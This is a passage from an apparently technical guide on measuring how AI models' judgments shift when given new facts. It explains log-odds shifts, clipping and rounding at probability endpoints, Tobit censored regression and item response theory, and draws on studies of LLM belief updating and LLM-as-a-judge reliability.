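
Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(likelihood ratio).

The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. The left side of the equation is the change in log-odds, and the right side contains only the strength of the fact. A model that follows Bayes' rule will therefore show the same log-odds shift wherever it starts, provided the fact is equally strong evidence in each case. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the shift is always log 4, or 1.39:

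| Baseline | Correct second answer | Raw change | Normalized gain | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.073 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.0075 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

The raw change from 0.50 is forty times the raw change from 0.99, although both updates are correct. Normalized gain is much more consistent in the upper half of the scale, where it varies only between 0.60 and 0.75. It is constant only if equally strong evidence removes the same share of the remaining doubt from every baseline. This is nearly true close to 1, where a fact with a likelihood ratio of 4 removes about three-quarters of the doubt. At low baselines the share is much smaller, so a correct update from 0.10 looks much weaker by this measure than one from 0.50.

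A log-odds shift measures how strong the model took the evidence to be, not how much the change matters in practice. Going from 50% to 80% is about the same log-odds shift as going from 99% to 99.75%, but a doctor might order treatment at 80% and not at 50%, and would rarely act differently at 99.75% than at 99%. Someone who wants to know whether new facts will change decisions should also report the raw change in probability.

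### Exact zeros, exact ones and rounding

Log-odds are infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers usually avoid this by clipping, which means replacing extreme answers with a cut-off value such as 0.99 or 0.999. The cut-off can then determine the result. Suppose Model D moves from 0.50 to 0.99 on every item, and Model E moves from 0.80 to 1.00:

| Upper cut-off | Model D's shift | Model E's shift |
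|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.21 |
| 0.999 | 4.60 | 5.52 |
| 0.999999 | 4.60 | 12.43 |

Model D is more responsive than Model E under the first cut-off but less responsive under the other two. We cannot tell from the recorded answers which ranking is right, because an answer of 1.00 does not show how close the model was to certainty.

Rounding distorts log-odds shifts even before an answer reaches the endpoint. If a model answers in whole percentages, a step from 50% to 51% is a shift of 0.04, while a step from 98% to 99% is a shift of 0.70. Random variation of one percentage point therefore counts almost eighteen times as much near the top as near 50%. A correct update from 99% to 99.75% is a shift of 1.39, but it would be recorded as a move from 99% to 100%. The recorded shift would then be zero with a cut-off of 0.99 and 2.31 with a cut-off of 0.999.

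Sampled answers have the same weakness. If all 60 of a model's sampled answers are yes, the observed proportion is 1. A common fix is to add half a response to each count, which gives odds of 60.5 to 0.5 and log-odds of 4.80. With 600 yes answers out of 600, the log-odds would be 7.09. The number of samples therefore acts as the cut-off, so a tester should at least draw the same number for every model and both answers. Token probabilities are usually not exactly 0 or 1, as long as the provider reports the probability of every relevant answer.

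If an answer format produces many endpoint answers, the tester should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs. If the ranking of the models changes with the cut-off, it does not show which model updates more.

### Three studies that use log-odds

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared each model's updates with those its own probabilities imply. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The change in log-odds between the two authors was the observed shift. To get the expected shift, they measured how likely the model was to produce that statement after each author's name.

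The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed shifts. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the ten models the researchers list individually and was generally higher in larger models. Because the researchers used token probabilities and compared two options at a time, they did not have to handle answers of exactly 0 or 1.

A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so a correlation can't show whether updates are the right size. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed on expected shifts, which was below 1 in every model they tested and between 0.30 and 0.48 in those ten. This suggests that the updates are too small, but errors in the expected shifts would also lower the slope, and the researchers say they do not know the cause. They tested only base models, which had not been trained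 to follow instructions, with at most about 15 billion parameters.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when someone suggests an answer to a model. For example, the model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They define the margin as the logarithm of the ratio of the suggested answer's probability to the correct answer's. By definition, the final margin equals the prior margin plus the shift caused by the suggestion.

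If a model follows Bayes' rule, raising its prior margin by one point raises its final margin by one point. They tested this in nine models doing arithmetic, and the final margin rose by only 0.20 to 0.65 points. The models gave their own earlier judgment too little weight, especially when the suggestion appeared to come from a tool rather than a user.

This finding implies that shifts can depend on the baseline even when measured in log-odds. Suppose a model keeps 0.4 of its prior margin and a suggestion adds 3 points. From a prior margin of −2, the final margin is 2.2, a shift of 4.2. From a prior margin of +2, it is 3.8, a shift of 1.8. The shift shrinks as the baseline rises, as it would under a ceiling, but log-odds have no ceiling, so this pattern can be a real feature of how the model updates. Kawada and Kellis tested suggested answers, not new facts about a case, so the size of the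 effect may differ in a judgment-update test.

The study also shows the practical advantage of margins. It compared how often models accepted their own typical mistakes with how often they accepted other wrong answers. Acceptance rates for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were at the ceiling, so the researchers could not measure this difference. The margins still varied, so the researchers could use them to estimate how much weight each model gave to its prior judgments.

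*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds to track updates over a sequence of facts. The researchers gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene, and revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time. After each result, the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers expressed shifts in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans. Adding up the shifts toward the truth gives the cumulative weight of evidence.

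After 16 results, this total was highest for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, at 4.37 decibans, and lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 1.39. Yet the Qwen model had the worst Brier score, 0.334, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. When Igoe and colleagues compared the updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, they found that the Qwen model's updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. A large log-odds shift in the right direction is therefore not enough to show that a model updates well.

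Clipping and rounding can also affect the measured size of updates. Their prompts asked for a probability with two decimal places, and they clipped answers to between 0.001 and 0.999 before checking the size of the updates. With this cut-off, a step from 0.01 to 0.00 counts as 10 decibans, more than twice the Qwen model's average total after 16 results. They also left out every update of exactly zero, which removed between 1% and 68% of the updates depending on the model. For the model at 68%, the check covers only the 32% of updates in which the stated probability moved. Igoe and colleagues add that random variation in sampled answers exaggerates how much models appear to overreact.

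All three studies report slopes below 1, but the slopes mean different things:

| Study | What the slope relates | Measured slopes | Meaning of a slope below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | The model's updates to the updates its own probabilities imply | 0.30 to 0.48 | Updates are too small |
| Kawada and Kellis | The final margin to the prior margin | 0.20 to 0.65 | The prior judgment gets too little weight |
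| Igoe and colleagues | The odds that the hypothesis is true to the model's updates | 0.13 to 0.89 | Updates are too large |

### When each rescaling is justified

Log-odds are the best choice when the answer is a probability, the recorded values rarely reach 0 or 1, and the new facts are equally strong evidence at every baseline. Bayes' rule then provides a standard that does not depend on how the tested models behave. A tester who also knows each fact's likelihood ratio can compare the observed shift with the correct one, which is more informative than comparing two models with each other.

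Normalized gain is reasonable when the endpoint is a true limit and a fact should remove a fixed share of the remaining distance. Probabilities that start above one half and should rise come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The tester should average before dividing, and should not treat a gain of 1 as a complete response if the scale may have limited the shift.

For ratings of wrongness or quality, neither rescaling has a similar justification. A tester could convert a 1-to-7 rating to a fraction of the scale and take its log-odds, but a rating of 4 does not mean that an act has a 50% chance of being wrong. The conversion would also give every rating of 7 infinite log-odds. Raw changes on items with ample room for the rating to move are easier to defend, if the tester has some reason to think that equal steps on the scale mean roughly the same thing. The log-odds of a particular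 verdict, such as "unsafe", do have a clear meaning, but they measure how likely the model is to give that verdict, not necessarily how dangerous it considers the prompt.

If two facts are independent given whether a statement is true, Bayes' rule requires the log-odds shift from both together to equal the sum of their separate shifts. A tester can check this when a model gives probabilities. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an invented result of equal strength in the opposite direction. The combined shift differed from the sum by an average of 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for the Qwen model without reasoning. For the Qwen model, the shift measured with one fact does not reliably predict that fact's effect when another is present.

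## Estimating change beyond the endpoint with censored regression

Censored regression tries to estimate the shift in the latent judgments, including those beyond the endpoint, whereas dividing by headroom and converting to log-odds both work on the recorded answers. It assumes that the latent judgments follow a particular distribution and uses the answers short of the endpoint to infer the judgments beyond it. The best-known version is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958.

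### How the Tobit model works

Suppose that a model's latent judgments follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the scale records everything above 7 as 7. The tester looks for the μ and σ that make the recorded answers most probable. Each answer contributes to this calculation in one of two ways:

- An answer inside the scale, such as 5.5, contributes the height of the normal curve at that point, φ((5.5 − μ)/σ)/σ.
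- An answer of 7 could come from any latent judgment of 7 or more, so it contributes the whole area under the curve above 7, which is 1 − Φ((7 − μ)/σ).

Here φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. The likelihood is the product of all the contributions, and statistical software finds the μ and σ that maximize it. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) describes the version with limits at both ends, in which an answer at the floor contributes the area below the floor.

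How much a ceiling hides depends on the latent mean. With σ = 1, let *d* be the distance from the latent mean up to 7. The recorded mean then falls short of 7 by *d* × Φ(*d*) + φ(*d*):

| Latent mean | *d* | Shortfall from 7 | Recorded mean | Share of answers at 7 | Mean after dropping the 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083 | 5.92 | 16% | 5.71 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 + 0.399 = 0.399 | 6.60 | 50% | 6.20 |
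| 8 | −1 | −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083 | 6.92 | 84% | 6.47 |

A latent shift from 6 to 7 raises the recorded mean by 0.68, but an equal shift from 7 to 8 raises it by only 0.32. The Tobit model estimates the latent mean from the recorded answers. If 84% of them are at the ceiling, the latent mean must be one standard deviation (σ) above it. Converting that distance to points requires a value for σ, which the model estimates from the answers between the endpoints.

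The last column shows why a tester should not discard the answers at 7. Censoring replaces values beyond a limit with the limit, so the tester still knows how many there were, whereas truncation removes them. After truncation, the two one-point shifts appear as 0.49 and 0.27, which are further from the true value than the shifts in the recorded means.

A Tobit estimate describes the latent mean. It is not the change in the mean of the recorded values, as the documentation for the software package *QuantileMix* (2026) points out. Someone who acts on the model's ratings sees only the recorded change of 0.32, so a tester should report both figures.

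### Modeling both answers together

A judgment-update test has two answers per item, and either can be at an endpoint. Wang and Li (2025) developed a Tobit model for such pairs in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*. It estimates the latent means of the first and second scores, and the difference between them is the estimated change. A shared factor raises or lowers both of a person's latent scores, which lets the two scores correlate.

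The correlation between the two judgments affects the uncertainty of the mean change. It also makes the baseline useful for estimating a second judgment that lies beyond the ceiling. Suppose the latent baselines average 6 and the latent second judgments average 7, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Two items have second answers at the ceiling of 7, but one had a baseline of 4 and the other a baseline of 6. The expected latent second judgment is about 7.2 for the first item and 7.5 for the other. Separate Tobit models for the two answers would give both items the same expected second judgment.

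Wang and Li tested the model on simulated scores, with 1,000 datasets for each of 128 combinations of settings. They compared it with an ordinary paired *t*-test, which treats scores at the ceiling as exact. These are the *t*-test's errors with 100 people and a latent correlation of 0.5:

| First scores at the ceiling | Change underestimated by, equal spread | Change underestimated by, second scores 1.5 times as spread out | False positives, second scores 1.5 times as spread out |
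|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 44% | 18% |
| 20% | 28% | 61% | 32% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% | 46% |

The false positives come from simulations in which the latent mean did not change. When the second scores are more spread out, more of them exceed the ceiling, so the recorded mean falls. This can easily happen in a judgment-update test, because facts that raise some judgments and lower others spread out the second answers. Larger samples make false positives more frequent. With 500 people and 30% of first scores at the ceiling, the *t*-test gave a false positive 99% of the time.

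The Tobit model's false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%, and its estimates of real changes were within 8% of the truth on average. Wang and Li got similar results whether they fitted it by maximum likelihood or by Bayesian estimation, which combines the likelihood with prior assumptions about μ and σ. The methods differed more on a harder problem, testing whether one variable changes the effect of another when both the predictor and the outcome have ceilings. With 50 or 100 people and many scores at the ceiling, maximum likelihood failed to find a solution in up to 19% of datasets. Bayesian estimation always found one, but with 50 people its estimates were off by as much as 20%.

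Wang and Li generated the scores from normal distributions with a sharp cutoff, so these results show how well the model works when its assumptions hold. They also applied the model to data from 96 people who tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of the scores were perfect the first time and 42% the second. The estimated average gain was 0.18 words (*p* = 0.094) with the *t*-test and 0.38 words (*p* = 0.045) with the Tobit model. Checking the larger figure would require giving the same people a longer list.

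A tester who wants to use the model should know about three details:

- In the published likelihood, an answer's contribution does not depend on the shared factor. Taken literally, the formula treats the two answers as independent, so anyone programming it should make each contribution conditional on that factor.
- The published formula for the *t* statistic uses the spread of the latent scores as if the researchers had observed all of them. In the word-recall example it would give about 2.5, but Wang and Li report 2.04, which implies a larger standard error. The larger one is more appropriate, because censoring loses information.
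- The Bayesian version assumes that the second latent scores are at least as spread out as the first. Facts that pull a model's judgments closer together would violate this, and the simulations did not include such a case.

### When the groups start at different levels

Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) show in *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* that the simplest way to use a Tobit model, calculating change scores and then fitting the model to them, can fail. They asked whether heavier patients benefit less from hip replacement, which mattered because some health organizations had proposed restricting the operation by body mass index (BMI). Patients reported their pain and mobility before and after surgery on the Oxford Hip Score, which runs from 0 to 48.

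The researchers first simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 patients. In most scenarios, their settings put about 17% of average-weight patients in the simulation at the floor before surgery and 54% at the ceiling afterward. The table shows how much each additional BMI category appeared to change the improvement:

| Scenario | True effect | Ordinary change scores | Tobit on change scores | Multilevel Tobit |
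|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only baselines differ by BMI | 0 | 1.10 | −0.72 | −0.01 |
| Only improvement differs by BMI | −3 | −1.36 | −3.04 | −3.03 |
| Both differ | −3 | −0.26 | −3.78 | −3.04 |
| Both differ, and patients with low baselines improve more | −3 | −0.23 | −4.83 | −3.01 |

Fitting a Tobit model to the change scores worked only when the groups had the same baselines, as they would in a randomized trial. AI models in a judgment-update test often start at different levels, so the first scenario, in which baselines differed, is the most relevant. BMI had no effect on improvement in that scenario, but ordinary change scores made heavier patients appear to benefit more, and the Tobit model of change scores made them appear to benefit less.

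The multilevel model avoids this by applying the limits to every recorded score before it estimates change. It gives each patient a latent starting level and a latent improvement, and adds measurement noise. Two scores per patient are not enough to separate this noise from real differences in improvement, so Sayers and colleagues gave the model in the table a third measurement. When they used only two, they had to choose a value for the noise themselves. Most estimates were still close to the truth, but the confidence intervals were too narrow. For AI models, a tester can estimate the noise by asking each question repeatedly in fresh conversations.

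The real data came from 162,513 patients. Ordinary change scores again suggested that heavier patients gained more, while Tobit regression on change scores suggested that they gained less. The multilevel model, with fixed values for the noise, found practically no relationship between weight and gain. Sayers and colleagues still recommend using a scale without floors or ceilings where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

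### Ceilings that squeeze answers together

The Tobit model assumes a hard ceiling, where answers follow the latent judgment exactly until they reach the limit. Under a soft ceiling, answers bunch up increasingly as they approach the limit and may never reach it. An expected rating calculated from token probabilities behaves this way. When it rose from 6.58 to 6.89 in the earlier example, a Tobit model would have treated both values as answers below the limit and corrected nothing. An average of 20 ratings has a similar problem, since one 6 among nineteen 7s gives 6.95. The tester should therefore fit the model to the individual ratings.

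Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated mainly soft ceilings and floors to see how well common tests perform. They did not fit a Tobit model, but they note that most evidence in its favor comes from data with a hard ceiling. They also explain that a severe enough hard ceiling hides any effect.

In their simulations, the groups always differed on the latent scale. As the limit compressed the scores, the estimated difference often shrank toward zero while its confidence interval narrowed, so the estimate looked more precise as it became less accurate. A Bayesian *t*-test always ended up favoring "no difference", and equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that two groups are practically the same, sometimes did too. A tester who used either method to show that a model ignores new facts could mistake a ceiling effect for a failure to update.

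No remedy worked in every case. Transforming the scores with logarithms or log-odds worked best for several kinds of continuous data. For one kind of whole-number data, tests based on ranks detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a *t*-test on log-odds. A *t*-test that discards the most extreme scores did worst overall. All the methods had trouble detecting when one factor changes the size of another's effect without reversing it. A tester would need to detect this to show, for example, that an injury matters more for one type of offense than for another.

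Šimkovic and Träuble also examined a dispute about moral ratings. A 2008 study by Schnall found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no effect, and Schnall argued that the replication's higher ratings had hit a ceiling. Another researcher's Tobit analysis of the replication found no significant effect either. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated ratings with an effect of the original size under increasingly strong ceilings. They concluded that the ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden such an effect.

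### Checking whether a ceiling explains a weak effect

A tester can also use the Tobit model to check whether a ceiling explains a weak result. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with human attitudes. Participants wrote a story with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, this raised support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

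To test whether a ceiling had hidden a larger effect on science funding, the researchers fitted a Tobit model to each attitude question and compared it with ordinary regression:

| Question | At the maximum, unrelated writing | At the maximum, policy story | Ordinary estimate | Tobit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science benefits people like me (1 to 5) | 27.4% | 27.6% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Preferred share of federal spending for the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency (0 to 100%) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
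| Personal importance of satellite cybersecurity (0 to 100) | 13.7% | 24.8% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The Tobit model barely changed the science estimates but raised those for all seven satellite questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore rejected the ceiling as an explanation. The evidence for this is reasonable, because a general rise in support for science should have moved some people from 4 to 5, and the share at 5 hardly changed. The evidence is weaker for people who would have answered 5 anyway, because neither method could have detected an effect limited to them. The Tobit estimate for the first question also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.19 to 0.23.

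The researchers randomly assigned the participants and compared their attitudes only after the task, which avoids the problem with change scores in the hip study. A tester could use the same design by presenting the case with the new fact in a random half of the fresh conversations and without it in the rest.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a simpler check of whether AI judges' scores fell between two conditions only because many had started near the maximum of 5. Scores that started near the maximum did tend to fall more, but those that started away from it also fell, by 0.23 points on average. The fall in these lower scores is more informative, because regression to the mean also makes high scores fall.

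### Do AI models' answers meet the assumptions?

The assumption of normality matters most, because recorded answers cannot show the shape of the distribution beyond the ceiling. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are 7. If the latent judgments behind them are all 7.1 in one case and all 9 in another, the recorded data are identical but the latent means differ by 0.57 points. Only the assumption of a normal curve lets a Tobit model produce a single estimate from such data, and finding a solution is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

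A tester can check the method on items with answers well inside the scale, where the full shift is observed. The tester replaces every answer above 4 with 4, fits the model and compares its estimate with the original shift. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a study that imposed artificial ceilings on real school test scores in this way. The Tobit model improved the estimates considerably, although ordinary regression also did reasonably well until the ceiling affected more than half of the scores.

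*Censored Regression Models with Endogeneity* (2026) lists several alternatives that don't assume normality, including median regression. If fewer than half of the answers are at the ceiling of 7, the median doesn't depend on how far beyond the ceiling the hidden judgments lie. But on a scale of whole numbers, the median may not move when the answers shift slightly, and once more than half of the answers are at 7, it gives only a lower limit for the median hidden judgment.

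The basic Tobit model also assumes that σ is the same for every item and does not change when the tester adds a fact. Suppose a fact leaves the latent mean at 7.5 but makes the model's judgments more consistent, so that σ falls from 1 to 0.5. The share of answers at 7 rises from 69% to 84%. A tester who assumes σ is still 1 would conclude that the latent mean rose by half a point. The tester can estimate σ separately before and after adding the fact, but only if enough answers fall between the endpoints both times.

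Ratings are also ordered categories, not continuous measurements. If a model rounds its latent judgment to the nearest whole number, a 6 covers 5.5 to 6.5 and a 7 covers everything from 6.5 upward. The likelihood should then use the probability that the latent judgment falls within the range for the observed rating. This still assumes evenly spaced borders between ratings, which is doubtful for a model that uses only a few of the available values. The ordered-category models in the next section estimate the borders from the data.

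A Tobit model assumes that a single process determines both how often answers reach the endpoint and how far the other answers move. An AI model that answers 7 whenever a case involves a death would violate this assumption, because its share of 7s could jump after a new fact while its other answers stayed the same. Comparing the change in the share of 7s with the change in the other answers is a useful first check, and *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) introduces a formal test of whether the Tobit model fits.

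An endpoint can be a true limit, and Wang and Li exclude such cases from their method. For example, someone who drinks no alcohol has a true value of zero, so a statistician should not estimate a negative amount. Likewise, a Tobit model fitted to probabilities might estimate a latent mean of 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. Log-odds from token probabilities are a better choice for such data.

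### Items with every answer at the endpoint

Suppose a model answers 7, the top of the scale, in all 20 samples for one item. The likelihood is (1 − Φ((7 − μ)/σ))²⁰, which keeps increasing as the latent mean μ rises, so there is no best estimate of μ. The data give only a lower limit. If μ were less than 1.08 standard deviations above 7, the chance of 20 straight sevens would be below 5%. The limit is therefore 8.08 if σ is 1 and 7.22 if σ is 0.2, and the item contains no information about σ.

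*Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) proves that Bayesian estimation with completely flat priors, which favor no values of the unknown quantities, gives a valid result only if the dataset contains at least two uncensored answers.

Whether an item says anything about the latent shift therefore depends on both sets of answers:

| Baseline answers | Answers after the new fact | Latent shift |
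|---|---|---|
| Average 4, none at an endpoint | Average 5, none at an endpoint | A rise of about 1 |
| Average 6, none at an endpoint | All 7 | A rise of about 1 or more |
| All 7 | Average 5, none at an endpoint | A fall of about 2 or more |
| All 7 | All 7 | Could be a rise, a fall or no change |

A Tobit model fitted to many items at once can still produce an estimate for the last row, but that estimate is based on the other items. Suppose an AI model raises its ratings of traffic offenses by two points when it learns of an injury, but always rates killings at 7 and ignores every new fact about them. If the analysis assumes that shifts are similar across items, it will estimate a rise of about two points for the killings too.

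In the first section's invented example, Model A's ratings rose from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 6 on two items, so its latent shift must be two points if it is the same on every item. Model B's second answers were all 7, so its data show only that the shift was at least one point on the two items that started at 6. A tester could estimate Model B's shift by assuming it equals Model A's, but the comparison was meant to test whether the two shifts are equal.

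With an informative prior, Bayesian software returns an estimate even for an item whose ratings are all sevens, so it is easy to miss how much of the estimate comes from the prior. To check, the tester can refit the model with a wider prior. If the item's estimate moves substantially, it came mostly from the prior.

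## Using item response theory to see where a test can detect change

Researchers can use censored regression to try to correct a test's results after collecting the answers. Item response theory (IRT) is more useful for planning a test, because it predicts which cases can reveal a shift in a given model's judgment. IRT, which comes from educational testing, places respondents and items on one unbounded scale and predicts each answer from the distance between them. In a judgment-update test, the respondent is an AI model and each item is a case for it to judge.

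### The two-parameter logistic model

Suppose the model has to say whether an act is wrong, yes or no. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a yes as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

- θ is the respondent's position on the latent scale. In an exam it is the student's ability, and here it is how readily the AI model condemns acts.
- *b* is the item's threshold, the position at which a respondent says yes half the time. An exam question's threshold is its difficulty. An act that nearly every model condemns has a low threshold.
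- *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises as θ passes *b*.

With *a* = 1.5, a model at the threshold answers yes 50% of the time, compared with 82% for a model one unit above it and 99% for a model three units above it.

### The graded response model for ratings

A 1-to-7 rating needs six thresholds, one for each step up the scale. In the graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969, the probability of a rating of at least *k* is

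P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ))),

where *b*ₖ is the position at which the respondent gives *k* or more half the time. The probability of a rating of exactly 5 is the probability of at least 5 minus the probability of at least 6. With only two possible answers there is one threshold, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model. The data determine the distances between thresholds, so the tester does not have to assume, as the basic Tobit model does, that the steps of the scale are equal.

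Suppose the six thresholds are one unit apart, from −2.5 to 2.5, and *a* is 1.5. If a new fact raises θ by one unit, the average rating rises by 0.97 points for a model that starts in the middle of the scale. It rises by 0.50 for a model that starts at the highest threshold, and by 0.01 for one that starts three units above that threshold.

Studies of AI judges usually swap the roles, giving the latent position to the text being judged and the discrimination and thresholds to the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that these thresholds are hard to compare when judges use different numbers of ratings. On a five-point scale, a judge that uses all five ratings provides data on four thresholds, while a judge that answers only 3, 4 or 5 provides data on two. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges by the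 latent positions of the texts. A model that answers only 1, 4 or 7 also has only two usable thresholds.

The graded response model needs fairly few parameters. *AGORA* (2026) uses it to combine the scores of several AI judges on small evaluation sets, and contrasts it with a full table of how often a judge gives each score at each true level. For a seven-point scale, the table has 49 cells per judge and the model has seven parameters.

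### A new fact as a shift on the latent scale

The classical source for measuring change with these models is the work of the psychologist Gerhard Fischer, including *Linear Logistic Models for Change* (1995). A new fact that moves the respondent's position by *s* changes θ to θ + *s*. Only the distance between θ and *b* affects the answer, so lowering the threshold *b* by *s* has the same effect. *Extended Rasch Modeling*, by Mair, Hatzinger and Maier, describes how this lets ordinary IRT software estimate change. The software treats the case without the fact and the case with it as two "virtual items" whose thresholds differ by *s*.

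In the Rasch model, a simpler version in which every item has a discrimination of 1, the shift can be estimated without knowing θ or *b*:

1. Before the fact, the odds of a yes are e^(θ − *b*). Afterward they are e^(θ + *s* − *b*).
2. The answer changes from no to yes with probability (1 − P before) × (P after), and from yes to no with probability (P before) × (1 − P after).
3. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second gives the odds after the fact divided by the odds before it, which is e^*s*.

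The estimated shift is therefore the logarithm of the number of changes toward yes divided by the number of changes toward no. Suppose a fact triples the odds of a yes, so that *s* is log 3, or 1.10. In 10,000 pairs of answers, the expected counts are:

| Baseline probability of yes | No to yes | Yes to no | Unchanged | Ratio | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 3 | 25 points |
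| 0.99 | 100 | 33 | 9,867 | 3 | 0.7 points |

The second model looks almost unresponsive when judged by the rise in probability, but the ratio is the same for both models. The ceiling still makes the second model's shift harder to measure, because only 133 pairs provide any information about it, compared with 5,000 for the first.

Fischer also developed a version with relaxed assumptions, in which each item may measure a different trait. *Measuring Change* (Rusch and Hatzinger, 2011) lists its conditions. The model discards every pair in which the answer stayed the same, so an infeasible item drops out instead of counting as a failure to update. Changes must occur in both directions, because the ratio of no-to-yes changes to yes-to-no changes is infinite if no answer moves from yes to no. This will often happen when a tester adds obviously aggravating facts and samples each answer once at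 temperature 0. The changes must also be independent of one another, and all items must have the same discrimination.

Equal discrimination is a hard condition for AI models to meet. If the discrimination is *a*, the method estimates *a* × *s*, so a model whose answers are less random appears to shift more. For an immediate yes-or-no answer, halving the sampling temperature doubles the log-odds of one option over the other. This doubles the estimated shift even though the model's response to the fact hasn't changed. A tester should therefore compare models at the same temperature, though some models' answers will still be more random than others'.

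### Item information

Item information measures how much one answer reveals about the respondent's position. In the two-parameter model it is

*I* = *a*²P(1 − P).

The standard error of the estimated position after *n* independent answers is about 1/√(*nI*). Information is highest when the respondent is exactly at the threshold, where P is 0.5 and *I* is *a*²/4. With *a* = 1.5, it falls quickly on either side:

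| Distance from the threshold | Probability of yes | Information | Rise in probability if θ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.01 |

An answer from a model three units above the threshold provides about 1/23 as much information as an answer from a model at the threshold, so the tester would need about 23 times as many samples to estimate the model's position with the same precision.

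A tester should therefore choose base cases, meaning the versions without the new fact, whose thresholds lie near the model's own position. To measure a shift, both answers have to be informative, since the variance of the estimated shift is the sum of the variances of the two positions. Suppose the fact should raise θ by two units and the tester takes 20 samples before it and 20 after it:

- If the model starts one unit below the threshold and ends one unit above it, the standard error of the shift is 0.55.
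- If it starts at the threshold and ends two units above it, the standard error is 0.76.
- If it starts three units above the threshold, all 40 answers will be yes about 79% of the time, and the test will usually show nothing.

The best base case is one whose threshold lies halfway between the model's positions before and after the fact. In this example, that is a case where the model condemns the act about 18% of the time at baseline. A tester can look for such cases by sampling the model repeatedly at baseline, without fitting an IRT model. Ratings have more thresholds, so their useful range is wider, but it still ends soon after the highest threshold.

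### When every answer is at the endpoint

As with the Tobit model, there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of θ if a model says yes in every sample or gives a rating of 7 every time. Items are also uninformative when every model answers them the same way. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers to 20,986 benchmark items from 114 models. They removed 1,685 items, or 8%, because every text-generating model gave the same answer. Many of these were clear-cut safety questions, which suggests that many of the cases a tester builds around obvious dangers will be uninformative.

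A prior makes the estimate finite but also determines how far beyond the threshold it lies. For example, suppose all 20 answers to a case with *a* = 1.5 are yes, and the prior is normal and centered on the case's threshold. The most probable position is then 1.8 units above the threshold if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 2.6 units if it is 2, and 4.4 units if it is 10.

The prior's effect on an estimated shift is easier to overlook. If the model gives another 20 yes answers after the new fact, the same prior produces the same estimate, so the estimated shift is exactly zero. A zero shift in this case is not evidence that the model ignored the fact.

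When someone answers every question correctly, their estimated ability can depend heavily on the estimation method. Jaehwa Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, studied a model that replaces the usual unbounded scale with one from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (mastery). In data from five Law School Admission Test questions, 298 of 1,000 people answered all five correctly. Maximum likelihood put all of them at 1.00. With a prior, the most probable value was 0.75 and the average of the plausible values was 0.67. On the unbounded scale, the maximum-likelihood estimate would have been infinite, which is easier to recognize as a failure than 1.00.

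Mair and colleagues similarly warn that ability estimates are unreliable for people with perfect scores, for whom the test was too easy, even when an assumed distribution of abilities makes those estimates finite.

### Changing the scale does not restore the information

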